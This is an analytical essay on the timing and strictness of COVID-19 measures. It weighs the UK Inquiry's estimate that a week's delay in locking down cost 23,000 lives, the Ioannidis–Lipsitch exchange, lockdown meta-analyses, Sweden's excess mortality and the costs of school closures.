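Some advisers thought acting too early could do harm. At a press conference on March 9, Whitty warned that people would tire of restrictions that started too soon, and might then stop complying just as the epidemic peaked. If people will comply for only a limited number of weeks, it makes sense to save those weeks for when they prevent the most infections.

The argument depends on how quickly people tire, and the government had little evidence about that. On March 16, hundreds of behavioral scientists published an open letter asking the government to share its evidence. Hallett attributes part of the confusion to how the government organized its advice. SAGE had a behavioral science subgroup, but the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioral teams, so it was unclear who was accountable for advice about fatigue.

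People were more patient than Whitty feared. The Inquiry found that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximizing compliance in the first lockdown. Fatigue was real, though. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) analyzed surveys from 14 countries and found that physical distancing declined over 2020, while mask-wearing increased. A decline over several months is a weak reason to delay the first measures by a week or two, though it is a reason to plan for a long epidemic.

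SAGE had a second reason to hesitate. On March 13 its members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to another peak once restrictions ended. The prediction was sound, because most people would still have no immunity, and Britain did have a second wave that winter. But it did not justify accepting a large first wave, because a later peak would come after hospitals had learned to treat the disease and possibly after scientists had developed a vaccine. Britain approved its first vaccine in December 2020.

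### Underestimating exponential growth

Most people are bad at judging how fast something will grow if it keeps doubling. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria tested this by showing people a series of numbers and asking them to extend it by intuition. One series was a fictional pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would be about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

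*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of the same bias, each with about 500 Americans, run in late March 2020. Participants tended to see the growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was. Warning them about the bias improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing. Instruction had not helped in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study, perhaps because the tasks were different.

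Neither experiment tested ministers or epidemiologists. SAGE's modelers knew how to calculate a doubling, so the bias more plausibly affected the politicians who had to decide how seriously to take their calculations, and the public whose support the politicians needed. A total of 273 cases in a country of 67 million does not feel like an emergency. But even a perfect understanding of exponential growth would not have corrected SAGE's wrong estimate of the doubling time, so SAGE would probably have benefited more from better data than from better intuition.

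### Ioannidis and Lipsitch in STAT

Two epidemiologists argued publicly about whether to wait for better data as the United States began to shut down. On March 17 the health news site STAT published *A fiasco in the making* by John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing unreliable medical research. Ioannidis (2020) warned that the pandemic might also be a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". No country had tested a representative random sample of its people, so nobody knew how many had caught the virus or what proportion of them would die.

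Ioannidis's best evidence on the death rate came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship whose passengers had nearly all been tested. Seven of about 700 infected people had died, or 1%, but the passengers were mostly elderly. After adjusting for age and allowing for other uncertainties, he thought the rate for the US population could be from 0.05% to 1%. If it was 0.3%, and 1% of Americans caught the virus, about 10,000 would die. He suggested that these deaths might go unnoticed among those from ordinary flu-like illnesses.

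Ioannidis also considered a scenario in which the virus killed more than 40 million people worldwide, though he did not endorse it. Even then, he thought lockdowns might do more harm than the virus. MedicalBrief reprints his closing argument that if lockdowns lasted months or years, the consequences would be unknown and billions of lives could eventually be at stake.

In a reply that STAT published the next day, *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, Lipsitch (2020) agreed that the United States had tested too little and that the death rate was uncertain. But he argued that governments did not need to know the number of infections and the risk of severe illness separately, because hospitals had to cope with the number of severely ill patients, which is the product of the two.

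Suppose a city has 100 patients in intensive care. If 1% of infections become that serious, about 10,000 people had caught the virus three weeks earlier. If only 0.1% do, the number was about 100,000. Each infection is a tenth as dangerous in the second case, but the city still has 100 patients now and will have many more soon. Italy and Wuhan had already shown how large the number of severe cases could become.

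The second case would be better news only if so many people had already caught the virus that it was about to run out of people to infect. Lipsitch thought this very unlikely. He put the reproduction number at around 2, which meant that nearly half the population would need immunity before the epidemic stopped growing. Countries that tested widely had perhaps one undetected infection for each detected one, so far fewer than half of their people could have had it. The virus would therefore not fade away by itself, which Ioannidis had suggested it might do.

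For the moment, Lipsitch saw only two options, long-term social distancing or overwhelmed hospitals. He conceded that months or years of distancing were hard to imagine, but proposed using the time gained to look for treatments, vaccines or other ways of coping. The two men had spoken by phone the day before Lipsitch's reply appeared and agreed on more than he had expected.

### What later evidence showed

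Later evidence strongly supports Lipsitch on the main point. The United States passed 10,000 deaths on April 6, less than three weeks after Ioannidis's article, even though most states had imposed restrictions. Ioannidis offered his figure as an illustration, not a forecast, but he assumed without evidence that only 1% of Americans would catch the virus. The death count from the *Diamond Princess* also misled him, because some infected passengers were still ill when he wrote, and the toll later rose to at least 13.

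Antibody surveys confirmed that populations were far from immune. In *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain*, Pollán, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues (2020) reported tests of more than 61,000 people between late April and mid-May. About 5% had antibodies, although Spain had just suffered one of the worst outbreaks in Europe. The fatality ratio of 0.5% to 1% that Hallett cites lies in the upper half of Ioannidis's range. Ioannidis's uncertainty was therefore reasonable, but his middle guess was too low for countries with many old people.

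Lipsitch was wrong about some things too. The virus spread faster than he assumed, and immunity in half the population would not have ended the epidemic permanently, because later variants spread more easily and reinfected people. South Korea had already found an alternative to both prolonged general distancing and overwhelmed hospitals, although it worked best for a country with enough tests. But the breakthrough he hoped for came within nine months, which made buying time more valuable than anyone could have known in March.

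Ioannidis was right that governments were imposing drastic measures without knowing how much harm the measures would do, and researchers still dispute how much they did. He was also right to want random testing, which would have given a much better picture of the epidemic than tests of travelers and hospital patients. But Spain and England did not publish the first results of their national surveys until mid-May, eight weeks after his article.

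## How much did a week's delay cost in 2020?

Britain advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on March 16 and locked down a week later, on March 23. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that the week's delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1, or 48% of the deaths in the first wave. A simple calculation from the doubling time gives a much higher percentage. Some statisticians doubt that the model the Inquiry used can produce a reliable figure.

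### From growth to deaths

An epidemic wave first grows and then shrinks. If daily infections grow at a rate g, peak at I and then shrink at a rate d, the total is roughly

total infections = I/g + I/d.

With a doubling time of 3 days, g is about 0.23 per day. If infections peak at 100,000 a day and then fall by 4% a day (d = 0.04), about 430,000 people catch the virus while the epidemic grows and 2.5 million while it shrinks. If 1% of them die, the wave kills about 29,000 people.

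The delay factor for 7 days is about 5, so if growth had stopped a week earlier, daily infections would have peaked at about 20,000. Both terms in the formula are proportional to the peak, so total infections and deaths would also have been about 80% lower. Most infections happen after the peak, but a lower peak reduces those too.

The estimated effect of a week's delay depends on the doubling time. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson argues that estimates of 3 days were somewhat too short because laboratories were testing more people each week. He calculates 3.7 to 4.2 days from new diagnoses in English hospitals. In *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (2020), Dropkin calculates a doubling time of 2.7 days (a growth rate of 0.254 per day) from registered deaths.

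| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Fewer deaths if growth stops a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 5.9 times | 83% |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% |
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 73% |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 68% |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 55% |

The last row uses the slowest growth that SAGE thought likely on March 16. Even that gives a larger reduction than the Inquiry's 48%.

### The Imperial College estimate

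The Inquiry's figure comes from a team at Imperial College London that included Ferguson. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modeled each of England's seven health service regions separately. They divided the population by age, with separate groups for care home residents and workers, and tracked how many people were susceptible, infected, in hospital, recovered or dead. They adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibodies in blood donors from March to early December 2020.

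The model estimated 48,600 deaths by July 1 with the lockdown on its actual date, 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier, and 132,800 with one a week later. The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 is the difference between the first two. The lockdown's end date mattered much less. Relaxing it two weeks sooner would have added about 9,400 deaths by December, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

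The 95% range for the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, a reduction of 21% to 67%. This range reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs, but not the possibility that the model itself was wrong. *Report 41*, an earlier version of the study from December 2020, estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700, or by 57%. The estimated number of lives saved hardly changed between the two versions, but the percentage reduction fell by ten points.

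### Why about half and not 80%?

Growth slower than a doubling every 3 days explains part of the gap. With a doubling time of 4 days, the simple calculation gives a reduction of 70%. Ferguson told the Inquiry that the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a smaller spring wave, and that this was why the estimate was not much larger than 48%. But he was describing deaths up to the end of November, and the published estimate stops on July 1, before the autumn wave began.

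Care homes probably explain more. Knock and colleagues estimated that 28% of deaths up to August 1 were in care homes, where infections kept rising during the lockdown. When they halved contact between residents and the outside population in the model, care home deaths barely changed, because an outbreak was very hard to stop once it had started. Suppose that an earlier lockdown had prevented none of these deaths and 70% of all the others. The total would then have fallen by

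0.72 × 70% = 50%.

This assumption is too extreme, since fewer infections outside care homes would have meant fewer outbreaks inside them. But it shows that care homes could account for most of the remaining gap. Immunity has a smaller effect. If fewer people had caught the virus in March, fewer would have been immune in April, so infections would have fallen a little more slowly.

People were also changing their behavior before the lockdown, which affects how much an earlier lockdown would have achieved by itself. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a much simpler model based only on the growth of confirmed cases in England. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the advice of March 16, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown.

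At 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week. Bringing both the advice and the lockdown forward by a week would have left 26% of the cases, which matches Arnold and colleagues' estimate of 74% fewer. If the advice had stayed on March 16 and only the lockdown had moved, it would have replaced a week of 6% daily growth, in which cases multiply by only 1.5. A rough calculation with the same growth rates gives about 38% fewer cases, or about half the benefit.

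### Estimates for other places and periods

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman used data on people's movements to model how the virus spread within and between US counties. They fitted the model to infections and deaths reported up to May 3, 2020, then reran it with each county's measures starting earlier. Arnold and colleagues list the study's results alongside other estimates.

| Place and period | Measure of harm | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
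|---|---|---|---|
| England to July 1 (Imperial College) | Deaths | 47% fewer | Not estimated |
| England to June 1 (simple growth model) | Confirmed cases | 74% fewer | 93% fewer |
| US counties to May 3 | Reported deaths | 54% fewer | 89% fewer |

In the American study, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by then. Acting another week earlier would have prevented an even larger share of the remaining deaths. If the epidemic had been growing steadily, each week would have prevented the same percentage, so this pattern suggests that growth was already slowing before most states told people to stay at home. The study relies on reported infections, which were a minority of all infections, and on the assumption that people would have complied just as well a week or two earlier.

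Arnold and colleagues also estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths in England by June 1. They are less sure of this number than of the fall in cases, because they assumed that deaths would fall by the same percentage as cases. The figure is probably too high because it includes care home deaths. For hospitals alone, they estimated about 21,000 fewer deaths.

Elsewhere, too, the value of acting sooner depended on how fast the virus was spreading. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, estimated that moving strict measures by five days would have greatly changed case numbers. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, puts the difference at threefold or more. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, which modeled the island of Ireland, found that starting the first lockdown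 a week earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios. The result for the second lockdown was inconclusive because people had been reducing their contacts before it began.

### The dispute over the 23,000

The Inquiry's executive summary stated that "modelling has established" the 48% reduction. Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that this turned speculation into fact. On the day the Inquiry's report was published, they had already complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the report often took premises at face value and did not properly justify its conclusion of "too little, too late".

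Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, summarizes critics' objections to the 23,000 figure. They argue that the model behind it relies on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading, how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions and how hospitals would have coped. They also say that the model doesn't separate the effect of the legal lockdown from that of voluntary changes in behavior, and that it was a scenario exercise, not a peer-reviewed study.

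The last point is mistaken, because Knock and colleagues published their work in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. The first is partly right. Researchers can use deaths and hospital records to estimate how fast a virus spread, but they can't observe how people would have responded to an order that nobody gave. Heneghan and Jefferson are also right that a scenario is a "what if", but so is any claim about how much harm a delay did, including the claim that it did little.

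Their objection about mixing two effects proved the most important. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, sent the Inquiry a letter titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that "established" overstated the certainty of the result. The regulator had also checked with Ferguson what the model had changed, and found that it started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, which the paper had not made clear.

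In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report says an earlier lockdown "could have" saved these lives. He did not think the second point changed anything, because Hallett had based her conclusion on all the evidence, not on one model.

Hallett's conclusion may well still hold, but the second point matters when judging what the government could have foreseen. A government could have acted on SAGE's revised case estimate of March 13 by locking down on March 16. To save the full 23,000 lives, however, it would also have had to introduce the voluntary measures on March 9, before SAGE revised its estimate and only four days after the first death in England. If Arnold and colleagues' growth rates are right, locking down a week earlier without moving the voluntary measures would have saved about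 half as many people, which is still thousands.

### Were infections already falling?

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, questions whether the lockdown stopped the growth in infections. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), he worked backward from daily deaths, using data on how long the disease takes to kill. He inferred that infections leading to death were declining before the lockdown took effect on March 24. In the *Spectator*, he called the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable" because it relied on infections surging right up to the lockdown.

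In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the Imperial model to test this. Knock and colleagues had represented changes in transmission as straight lines that could change direction only on the dates of major policy changes. This made the model more likely to attribute a turning point to a policy. Wood and Wit used a smooth curve that could bend at any time, and changed some assumptions about how quickly people fell ill. They found that the reproduction number had probably dropped below 1 some days before the lockdown, and concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date.

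Ferguson's hospital figures show that infections were still growing quickly in the middle of March. English hospitals diagnosed 2,836 new patients in the week of March 16 and 9,117 the following week. People typically reached hospital about nine days after infection, so these figures roughly compare infections from March 7–13 with those from March 14–20. More testing may have exaggerated the increase. The figures also provide little information about the disputed last few days before the lockdown. Wood's method is less reliable for those days too, because the time from infection to death varies by weeks, which blurs any sudden change in infections.

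The disagreement is mainly about which measures worked. If Wood is right, the advice of March 16, the closures of March 20 and people's own caution had already reversed the epidemic's growth, so an earlier lockdown by itself would have saved fewer lives. But whatever stopped the growth would have saved many more lives a week earlier. That conclusion depends only on the rapid growth in early March and the assumption that people would have responded in much the same way.

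The second assumption may be wrong. By March 9, Britain had reported only a few deaths, and people may have become cautious partly because of frightening news from Italy and from British hospitals. An earlier appeal might have changed their behavior less. The models can't rule this out, because they all assume that earlier measures would have worked as well as the actual ones did.

### Comparisons between countries and cities

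Comparing places that acted at different stages of their epidemics avoids some of these assumptions. Greece restricted movement nationwide on March 23, the day the UK announced its lockdown. By then, Greece had reported 17 deaths and the UK more than 300. By July 1, Greece had reported fewer than 20 deaths per million people, compared with more than 600 in the UK. Italy and Spain locked down before the UK but had very high death tolls because their epidemics were further along.

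These comparisons show that the stage of the epidemic matters more than the calendar date, but they can't isolate the effect of a week's delay. Greece had closed its schools and restaurants earlier in March, and probably started with fewer infected travelers. Ferguson writes that the timing and strength of measures explain much but not all of the variation in deaths across Europe. Age, health, hospital capacity and infections in care homes also affected the number of deaths.

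*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compares regions by when they introduced their orders and reports only a modest effect of about a day on how long cases and deaths took to peak. The association was stronger for regions that acted late. But the date of a peak is weak evidence of its height, and therefore of how many people died.

Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of England, although the lockdown started everywhere on the same day. With a doubling time of 4 days, a two-week delay multiplies infections by 11. Yet London's estimated death rate in the first wave was 96 per 100,000 people, only slightly above the national rate of 86. Londoners are younger, and an infection there was less likely to be fatal, at 0.63% compared with 1.00% nationally. These rates imply that London had about 1.8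 times as many infections per person as England as a whole.

That is a real difference, but far less than elevenfold. The comparison is flawed because the national figures include London and infected Londoners carried the virus to other regions, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates that only multiply deaths by the delay factor.

The 1918 flu pandemic provides older evidence, because American cities closed schools, churches and theaters at different stages of their outbreaks. In 2007, Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch compared 17 of these cities. Philadelphia let a large parade go ahead and closed public places about two weeks after its first reported cases, while St. Louis closed them within two days of its first cases. Philadelphia's weekly excess death rate peaked at about eight times the peak rate in St. Louis.

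These two cities were an extreme pair. Across all 17 cities, those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than the others. Their total death rates were only about 20% lower, and this difference was less certain statistically. Martin Bootsma and Ferguson, also writing in 2007, estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%. Many cities had acted too late or lifted restrictions too soon, and the flu then returned to people who still had no immunity.

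An early response can therefore postpone deaths without preventing them, unless something improves in the meantime, as it did in 2020. Knock and colleagues estimated that the national fatality ratio fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave, probably because doctors had learned to treat the disease better and hospitals were less crowded. Britain also began vaccinating people in December. But Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures too.

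The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths covers only the first wave. The BBC notes in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that the Inquiry does not claim the UK's total for the whole pandemic, about 227,000 deaths, would have been lower.

### Would milder measures have been enough?

The Inquiry also suggests that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the government had introduced its March 16 advice sooner, though these two possibilities depend on different evidence.

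An earlier lockdown could plausibly have been shorter because infections rose much faster than they fell. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, each day of delay took nearly five days of lockdown to undo. They calculated that if both the advice and the lockdown had come a week earlier, cases would have fallen to their actual June 1 level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. This assumes that the government would have lifted the lockdown once cases reached that level. Ferguson also argues that acting early costs the economy no more than acting late because the measures can end sooner.

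Milder measures could have avoided the lockdown altogether only if they had brought the reproduction number below 1. Starting them earlier would have meant fewer infections, but if they only slowed the epidemic, it would have kept growing. Arnold and colleagues estimate that cases were still doubling about every 12 days after the advice of March 16. If the government had given that advice two weeks sooner, there would have been about a sixth as many cases when the actual lockdown began, and cases would have taken another 32 days to reach the actual number. On these figures, earlier advice would have postponed the lockdown by about a month.

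Britain could have used that month to expand testing and contact tracing, which might have made a lockdown unnecessary, but free testing for the general public began only on May 18. If Wood's reconstruction is correct, the country might not even have needed the extra month, because the measures before the lockdown were already enough to stop infections from growing. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) examines several European countries and questions whether full stay-at-home lockdowns were needed to reverse waves of infection.

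Sweden stopped its first wave with mostly voluntary measures. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved older students to remote learning, but kept most businesses and primary schools open. Ferguson reports that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in many other European countries. But Sweden's reproduction number took longer to fall below 1 than Denmark's or the UK's, and it fell by less overall. Ferguson writes that "we will never know" whether British people would have responded to advice in the same way, which depends as much on culture as on epidemiology.

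Britain's experience that autumn was mixed. The Inquiry credits Scotland's quick, strict local measures with avoiding a nationwide lockdown at the time. In England, Knock and colleagues estimated that local restrictions slowed the virus in most regions but did not stop its growth. Ferguson thinks largely voluntary measures might have been enough in some areas but not in others. But by October, shops and workplaces had safety precautions that did not exist in March, so measures that worked then might have failed in the spring.

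Milder measures would have done less harm and so needed less evidence to justify them, which made them worth considering in February. In his *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson recalls a fair amount of discussion about when restrictions might become necessary, but says that the harms of overreacting and underreacting "were never formally assessed".

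## Were the COVID-19 measures themselves an overreaction?

Britain's official inquiry blames ministers for acting too late, but many people think governments kept schools and businesses closed for far too long and treated anyone who objected as a crank. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make the best-known case for this in their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake*, which they aim mainly at scientists, journalists and academics like themselves.

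They argue that governments ignored their own pandemic plans. Macedo told a seminar at Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that in 2019 the WHO had rated the evidence for distancing and school closures as very weak. Earlier plans had also warned that politicians would be tempted to impose such measures to show they were in charge. But weak evidence meant that nobody had tested the measures properly, not that they had failed. The WHO was also writing about influenza, and it advised against contact tracing, which later helped South Korea control COVID-19.

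### Schools, money and dissent

The case against long school closures is the most convincing part of the critique. Every American state had closed its public schools by March 25, 2020, and, according to the Claremont Review of Books, the closures lasted a full year longer in some states than in others. Macedo and Lee write that by mid-May, children in 22 European countries had been back at school for three to four weeks, and European education ministers had heard of no significant rise in infections.

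American school districts therefore had useful evidence before the autumn term. Macedo and Lee cite research finding that support for Donald Trump and the weakness of teachers' unions predicted reopening much better than the local severity of the pandemic. The public health law scholar Wendy Parmet criticizes their book in *Reflections and Revisionism*, but she agrees that students suffered and points out that many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools. Not all parents wanted schools open, though. A critical care doctor writing in the Boston Review says working-class people were more likely to favor closures, perhaps because they feared a child would infect a sick parent or grandparent.

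Test scores give a rough measure of the learning loss. In PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, or roughly three-quarters of a year of learning. Closures probably caused only part of the drop, because scores fell by about 20 points even in Sweden, where most children under 16 stayed in school.

The economic costs were enormous, but it's hard to say how much of them to blame on the restrictions. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* assumes that the British measures saved at most 300,000 lives, with ten years of life left on average, and cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. Each year of life then cost

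£1 trillion ÷ (300,000 × 10) = about £333,000.

The National Health Service usually applies a limit of about £30,000 per year of life when it decides whether to pay for a new drug. Counting the whole £1 trillion overstates the cost of the restrictions, because many people would have stopped traveling and eating out anyway. But if voluntary caution caused most of the economic damage, it presumably also saved many of the lives, so the restrictions' cost per year of life saved might not be much lower.

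The paper also warns that economic damage can shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas of England widened by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK. If the pandemic's economic shock did similar harm, the response would take away three or four times as many years of life as it saved. Nobody knows yet whether the shock will do that much harm, and the 2008 crisis alone may not explain the wider gap, because several years of government spending cuts followed it.

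Some health officials tried to discourage debate about these harms. In October 2020 three epidemiologists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life. Critics in public health and government soon called it "dangerous" and "fringe", according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Parmet finds it troubling that Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, two of the government's most senior scientists, tried to quell the discussion.

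The proposal had serious flaws. Parmet cites an estimate that more than 176 million Americans, over half the population, had a condition that put them at high risk, and the declaration did not explain how to separate them from everyone else. The epidemic modeler Joshua Weitz adds in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid* that the proposal could have caused a large wave of infections just before vaccines arrived. Open debate would have brought out these objections without anyone having to suppress the idea.

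Collins later admitted that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and "zero value" to disrupting people's lives. The 1976 advisory committee made a similar mistake when it treated acting as if it had no downside.

### Did mandatory lockdowns save many lives?

Even a costly lockdown might be worthwhile if it prevented enough deaths. In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) combined estimates from 22 studies of the spring of 2020 and found that lockdowns had a small effect on COVID-19 deaths. They defined a lockdown as any policy with at least one compulsory measure. Eight of the studies used the Oxford stringency index, which scores government responses from 0 to 100. Their combined estimate was that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States, which scored about 75, reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% compared with a policy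 of recommendations alone, which scored 44. Adding up separate estimates for individual measures gave a reduction of 10.7%, or about 23,000 deaths avoided in Europe.

Avoiding other people may still have helped, despite these figures. Herby and colleagues think compulsion added little because people mostly protected themselves voluntarily. They also suggest that announcing a lockdown may have alerted people to the danger, in which case even mild rules could have changed behavior a great deal.

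The 3.2% figure is less certain than it looks. The eight estimates behind it range from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more, and their simple average is 8.9% fewer. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to statistically precise studies, and the three studies that found the smallest effects account for about three-quarters of the total weight. A precise study can still be biased, for example if governments tightened their rules when they expected deaths to rise. Herby and colleagues reply that most governments copied their neighbors and locked down before they had many deaths.

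Averaging also hides the importance of timing. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that restrictions change how fast a virus spreads rather than prevent a fixed number of deaths. Since a week's delay could increase infections severalfold, a review that averages early and late lockdowns could find a small effect even if early ones worked very well.

Critics also complained about the studies that Herby and colleagues left out. Cochrane Austria, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, assessed an earlier version of their review and noted that its selection criteria focused more on excluding studies than on including them. *A Reply to "Comment on 'A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis'"* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023) defends leaving out a well-known study that credited lockdowns with saving three million lives in Europe. That study attributed every fall in transmission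 to government measures, so banning public events seemed to have almost no effect in Denmark but a huge effect in Sweden.

That exclusion is reasonable. Leaving out studies that looked only at timing is harder to defend. Herby and colleagues adopted this rule in September 2021, after publishing their research plan, and failed to make it public. They argue that many timing studies do not distinguish voluntary changes from compulsory ones. But without those studies, the review offers little evidence on whether Britain should have locked down a week earlier.

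Macedo and Lee do address timing. Lee told the Penn LDI seminar that American states with earlier stay-at-home orders did not have fewer deaths. This could be because states acted at different stages of their epidemics, but Macedo and Lee say the result holds without the Democratic states hit earliest and hardest. They also cite a study by Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, who tried nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no clear pattern linking government policies to outcomes. By contrast, the least vaccinated state had 1.6 times the COVID-19 death rate of the most vaccinated one, so comparing states can reveal a large effect when there is one.

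Macedo and Lee conclude that the benefits of the measures are "unproven", not that they were zero. A letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly disputes their statistics and argues that better control, mostly short of lockdowns, could have prevented 300,000 American deaths before vaccines became widely available. Weitz argues that reducing infections in 2020 delayed many people's first exposure to the virus until after vaccination, when it was much less dangerous to them.

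These views conflict less than they appear to. There is fairly good evidence that strict orders added little to voluntary caution, at least for the average lockdown in rich countries. But that evidence does not show that people could have carried on as normal, or that the timing of their caution didn't matter.

### What Sweden can show

Sweden never imposed a general lockdown, so it is an obvious comparison for countries that did. In 2020 its deaths rose much more than its neighbors' but less than those of many countries with strict lockdowns. *Sweden's 2020 death spike lower than much of Europe, data shows* compares each country's deaths that year with its average for the previous four years.

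| Country | Excess deaths in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Norway | None |
| Finland | 1% |
| Denmark | 1.5% |
| Sweden | 7.7% |
| Belgium | 16.2% |
| Spain | 18.1% |

Over three years, Sweden looks much better. The Hub reports excess deaths of 4.4% for 2020–2022, the lowest rate in Europe, compared with 12.3% in Italy. Sweden's exact rank depends on how many deaths statisticians would have expected without the pandemic. The Irish Times' *'You have to understand how a society works'* (2023) gives about 98,000 Swedish deaths in 2020, 92,000 in 2021 and 95,000 in 2022, or 285,000 in all. The excess is 5.6% if the expected number is 90,000 a year, but 4.4% if it is 91,000. Still, Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health told The Local (2023) that most methods put all the Nordic countries among the lowest in Europe.

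Norway is the most useful comparison for Sweden. *Mortality in Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic 2020–22* (2023) reports 477 COVID-19 deaths in Norway in 2020 and 9,737 in Sweden. Sweden has about twice as many people, so its death rate was more than ten times as high. The two countries counted COVID-19 deaths differently, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Yet according to *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, Norway's excess mortality per person by the end of 2022 was closer to Sweden's than any other country's was.

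Norway's early restrictions may still have postponed many deaths, which has value. An elderly Swede who died in April 2020 instead of late 2022 lost more than two years of life, but the three-year total is the same either way. But the three-year figures do show that a country could avoid a strict lockdown without having one of Europe's worst death tolls, which many people had predicted for Sweden.

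Five studies have estimated what would have happened if Sweden had locked down. Each built a "synthetic Sweden", a mix of countries that did lock down, weighted so that its figures matched Sweden's before the lockdowns began. One estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths by 38%. Another estimated that a lockdown would have prevented about 3,400 deaths, but this result was not statistically significant.

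*A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) argues that these studies mistake the effect of an early outbreak for the effect of policy. Four of them had only two to four weeks of pre-lockdown data to match. Herby divided Sweden into four groups of regions by the date of their winter school holiday. Skiers whose holiday fell in the ninth week of the year, including many from Stockholm, had brought back more infections from the Alps. None of the four groups locked down, but the method suggested that a lockdown would have helped greatly only in the ninth-week group. Herby concludes that the method was detecting where the virus had arrived early.

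That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but an effective lockdown could have produced a similar pattern, because it would have prevented the most deaths where the virus was already widespread.

### When to start, how strict to be and when to stop

Governments had to decide when to start COVID-19 measures, how strict to make them and when to end them. They could get one of these decisions right and another wrong, but people who argue about overreaction often treat the response as a single choice.

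The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the claim that it was wrong to lock down on March 23, but blames ministers for letting a lockdown become necessary. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* also criticizes all four governments for not properly examining what closing schools would do to children.

The critics' case is weakest for the first weeks. The philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall argue that even if the measures did more harm than good, that would not make them bad decisions at the time. Officials had seen hospitals overwhelmed in Italy and New York, and the available data suggested that more than 1% of infections were fatal. In late April, 80% of Americans approved of the stay-at-home orders. Given what was known at the time, it is much harder to defend keeping American schools closed that autumn, after months of evidence from Europe.

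Stricter rules also did not always make people safer. O'Connor and Weatherall write that several states told people that going to work or church was safer than going to a beach or playground, although the virus spread much less outdoors. Herby and colleagues suggest that closing parks and beaches may have pushed people to meet indoors. Officials could have allowed more outdoor activity without giving up much protection.

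Starting a response too late can also make it end too late. Arnold and colleagues estimate that each day of delay in England added nearly five days of lockdown. If people remember the lockdown as far too long, the late start may be the reason. The same problem returned in the autumn. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's four-week lockdown in November. Wales received advice on October 5 to tighten restrictions but did not begin a two-week lockdown until October 23.

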